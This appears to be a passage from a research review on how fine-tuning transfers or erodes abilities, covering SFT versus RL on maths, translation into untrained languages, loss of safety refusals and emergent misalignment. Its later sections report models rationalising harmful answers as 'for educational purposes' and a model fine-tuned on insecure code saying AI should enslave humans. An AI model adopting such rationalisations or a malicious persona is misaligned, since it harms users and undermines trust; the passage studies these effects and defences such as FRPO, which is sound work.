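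SFT's losses on the last group of tests may also be partly due to answer format. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains false information, so guessing should score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2.3%, which suggests that it usually failed to answer in the expected form. It also carried patterns from maths into other tasks. When asked for a resignation email, it gave words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" a much higher probability than the base model did.

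### Do the maths results hold up?

The advantage of RL depends on the model and the test. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* used Huan and colleagues' maths problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 12B, which is already a chat model. RL improved performance on some untrained tasks and reduced it on others.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after RL | Gemma before | Gemma after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
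| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

The same Qwen base model scored 54.3 on ACPBench here and 10.7 in Huan and colleagues' test. Much of the planning improvement they reported may therefore have come from how they ran the test.

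SFT can also transfer better than the first comparison suggested. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long solutions. After one pass through the data, the results resembled Huan and colleagues', with large gains in maths and small gains or losses elsewhere. When training continued for eight passes, many of the non-maths scores recovered and rose above the base model's. The model's answers grew very long early in training, then shortened as its scores recovered.

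The kind of solution mattered too, as the scores after eight passes show.

| Training data | Competition maths | Programming | Science | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human maths solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
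| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Countdown requires only simple arithmetic, so it could not have taught the model science. Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures such as checking an answer and abandoning a failed approach. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse after training on the long maths solutions, perhaps because it copied their length without learning to use the procedures. These experiments started from base models, and eight passes might do more harm to a finished chat assistant.

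Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that SFT had too little data in earlier comparisons with RL. In their experiments, RL generated eight answers to each maths problem, while ordinary SFT used one. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and ordinary SFT did worse. When SFT used about 138,000 answers, as many as RL, it generalised about as well. Roughly 98,000 of those answers were wrong, but they may have contained useful steps.

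The best SFT mixture did better than RL, but 90% of its answers came from a model already trained with RL. This suggests that SFT can pass on what RL produces, but not that a developer can skip RL.

### Better use of old abilities, or new ones?

Better elicitation means that a model more often uses an ability it already had. One way to check for this is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If that model sometimes succeeds, training may only have made success more likely.

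After RL on maths alone, Qwen3-14B solved 25.8% of a set of programming problems on its first attempt, up from 19.7%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 63.7%, compared with 63.1% for the base model. The training made correct programs more likely without greatly widening the range of problems the model could solve.

By contrast, the share of BoxNet planning puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. This is better evidence of a new ability, but not proof, because the base model might have solved more of them with further attempts.

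*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* explains both transfer and forgetting as changes in which strategies a model prefers. If *M* is the set of strategies that work on a new problem and *S* is the set that the maths training favours most for it, the model's chance of choosing a working strategy after RL is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to those strategies. Suppose it tries every possibility 50% of the time, sorts the data first 30% of the time and uses binary search 20% of the time. If maths training favours sorting and binary search, and only binary search works, the chance of success rises from 20% to 40%. If only trying every possibility works, the chance falls from 50% to zero.

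The formula holds for a simplified model of training, but real answers show some of the same narrowing. In 16 attempts at each question, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies before RL and 2.66 afterwards. About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts, although a larger sample might have included some of these strategies.

Learning the answer format can also be mistaken for learning a new skill. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model scored 13% on a standard maths test before training, largely because it did not follow the required answer format. SFT on a different mathematical task raised the score to 55%, and RL raised it to 65%. Much of the gain from SFT could have come from learning the format, but this is less likely to explain the gain from RL, because SFT had already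 taught the format.

### When does an untrained language gain?

Fine-tuning a capable model on a modest amount of translation data often improves its translation of languages not in that data, provided the new requests resemble the training requests. Translation of those languages can get worse if training teaches the model to associate a source language with the wrong output language, or if the dataset is very large relative to the model.

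Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 117,000 sentence pairs, each combining English with Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. The training data included no Hebrew, Japanese or Ukrainian. The table gives COMET scores before training, after training with English instructions, and after training with instructions in the target language.

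| Translation | Before | English instructions | Target-language instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pairs | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Untrained language into English | 81.1 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| English into untrained language | 71.8 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Between two trained languages other than English | 63.8 | 57.2 | 70.9 |

Translation improved for the untrained languages but got worse between two trained languages, such as German to Czech. Every German sentence in the training data was paired with an English translation, so the model learned to respond to German with English. On these pairs, the share of responses in the requested language fell from 85% to 22%. Writing the instructions in the target language during training raised that share to 82%, so most of the failure came from choosing the wrong language.

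More data made the losses worse. In another experiment with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, fine-tuning on 12,000 sentences per language pair barely changed other translations. Losses began at 120,000 sentences and were severe at 1.2 million. Larger models lost less. LoRA had no clear advantage over full fine-tuning.

Training on more combinations of languages can prevent the model from always answering in English. In *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, Stap and Monz (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Tower base model on all 30 translation directions between six languages. When translating between six other languages, the model answered in the wrong language 65% of the time before this training and 31% of the time afterwards.

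*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* scores quality from 0 to 1, counting an answer in the wrong language as zero. The average for translation directions not used in training rose from 0.253 to 0.490. Dividing by the share of answers in the right language gives the average score for those answers alone, which was about 0.72 before training and 0.71 afterwards. The model therefore seems to have improved mainly by answering in the right language more often, not by translating better when it did.

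Training a 13-billion-parameter model only on translation into and out of English made it worse at the untrained directions. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 39% to 80%, probably because it overfitted to the narrower data. A 7-billion-parameter model improved with the same data, so larger models aren't always less prone to this problem.

Including all 12 languages eliminated wrong-language answers. It also raised the score on the original 30 directions to 0.880, from 0.876 after training only on those involving English. Adding five more languages lowered that score by 0.003, so the benefit to well-supported languages was small and soon levelled off.

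### Losing a trained restraint

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. In the best-known early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from under 1% to about 16%.

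Training on school maths can have a similar effect. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, first used RL to teach Mistral and four sizes of Qwen to refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K maths problems at different learning rates, with and without LoRA.

Scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the models' KL divergence from their starting points increased. Helpfulness dropped sharply in every model at about 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less. Because helpfulness also fell, some of the damage was not specific to safety. The safety training used only 2,000 prompts, so a commercial model's refusals might be more durable.

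Sabbaghi and colleagues propose making the original safety training more robust. Instead of maximising the average reward, their method, FRPO, maximises

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

where *r* is the reward for an answer and a smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 on 90% of answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but with λ at 0.2 it scores only 0.45 on this measure, compared with 0.8 for the first. FRPO therefore favours the more consistent model, whose rewards should fall less if later fine-tuning makes its worst answers more common.

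After training on GSM8K, models that had first been trained with FRPO refused more harmful requests than models first trained with ordinary RL, and their maths scores were similar. FRPO has to come before the specialised training, so it is mainly useful to the company that makes the original chat model.

Long reasoning can also weaken refusals when models use it to justify answering harmful requests. Models did this more often after Ren and colleagues' maths training, for example by reasoning that the information was "for educational purposes". A program found such justifications in 67% of the Qwen model's responses, compared with 6% for the base model and 31% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals.

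### Acquiring a new disposition

A model that has lost a restraint gives harmful answers when someone asks for them. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow, seemingly unrelated task also gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The researchers had chosen questions that tended to reveal the problem, so 20% is not an estimate for everyday conversation.

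The effect depended on the apparent intent behind the code. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted them far more often than the insecure-code model did, but was much less likely to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model's misalignment was therefore more than a greater willingness to comply with harmful requests.

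The main later explanation is that the training makes the model act like a different kind of character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' internal activity before and after such training. They found a pattern they called a "toxic persona", which was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

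On this account, the model had already learned from pretraining how a malicious character might talk, and training on insecure code made it more likely to take on that role. Accurate translations are unlikely to have the same effect, so weaker refusals are the more likely problem for a translation developer. A dataset of deliberately misleading translations would be closer to the insecure code. Tests that contain only harmful requests could miss a shift toward the malicious role, so a developer should also check how the model answers ordinary questions.
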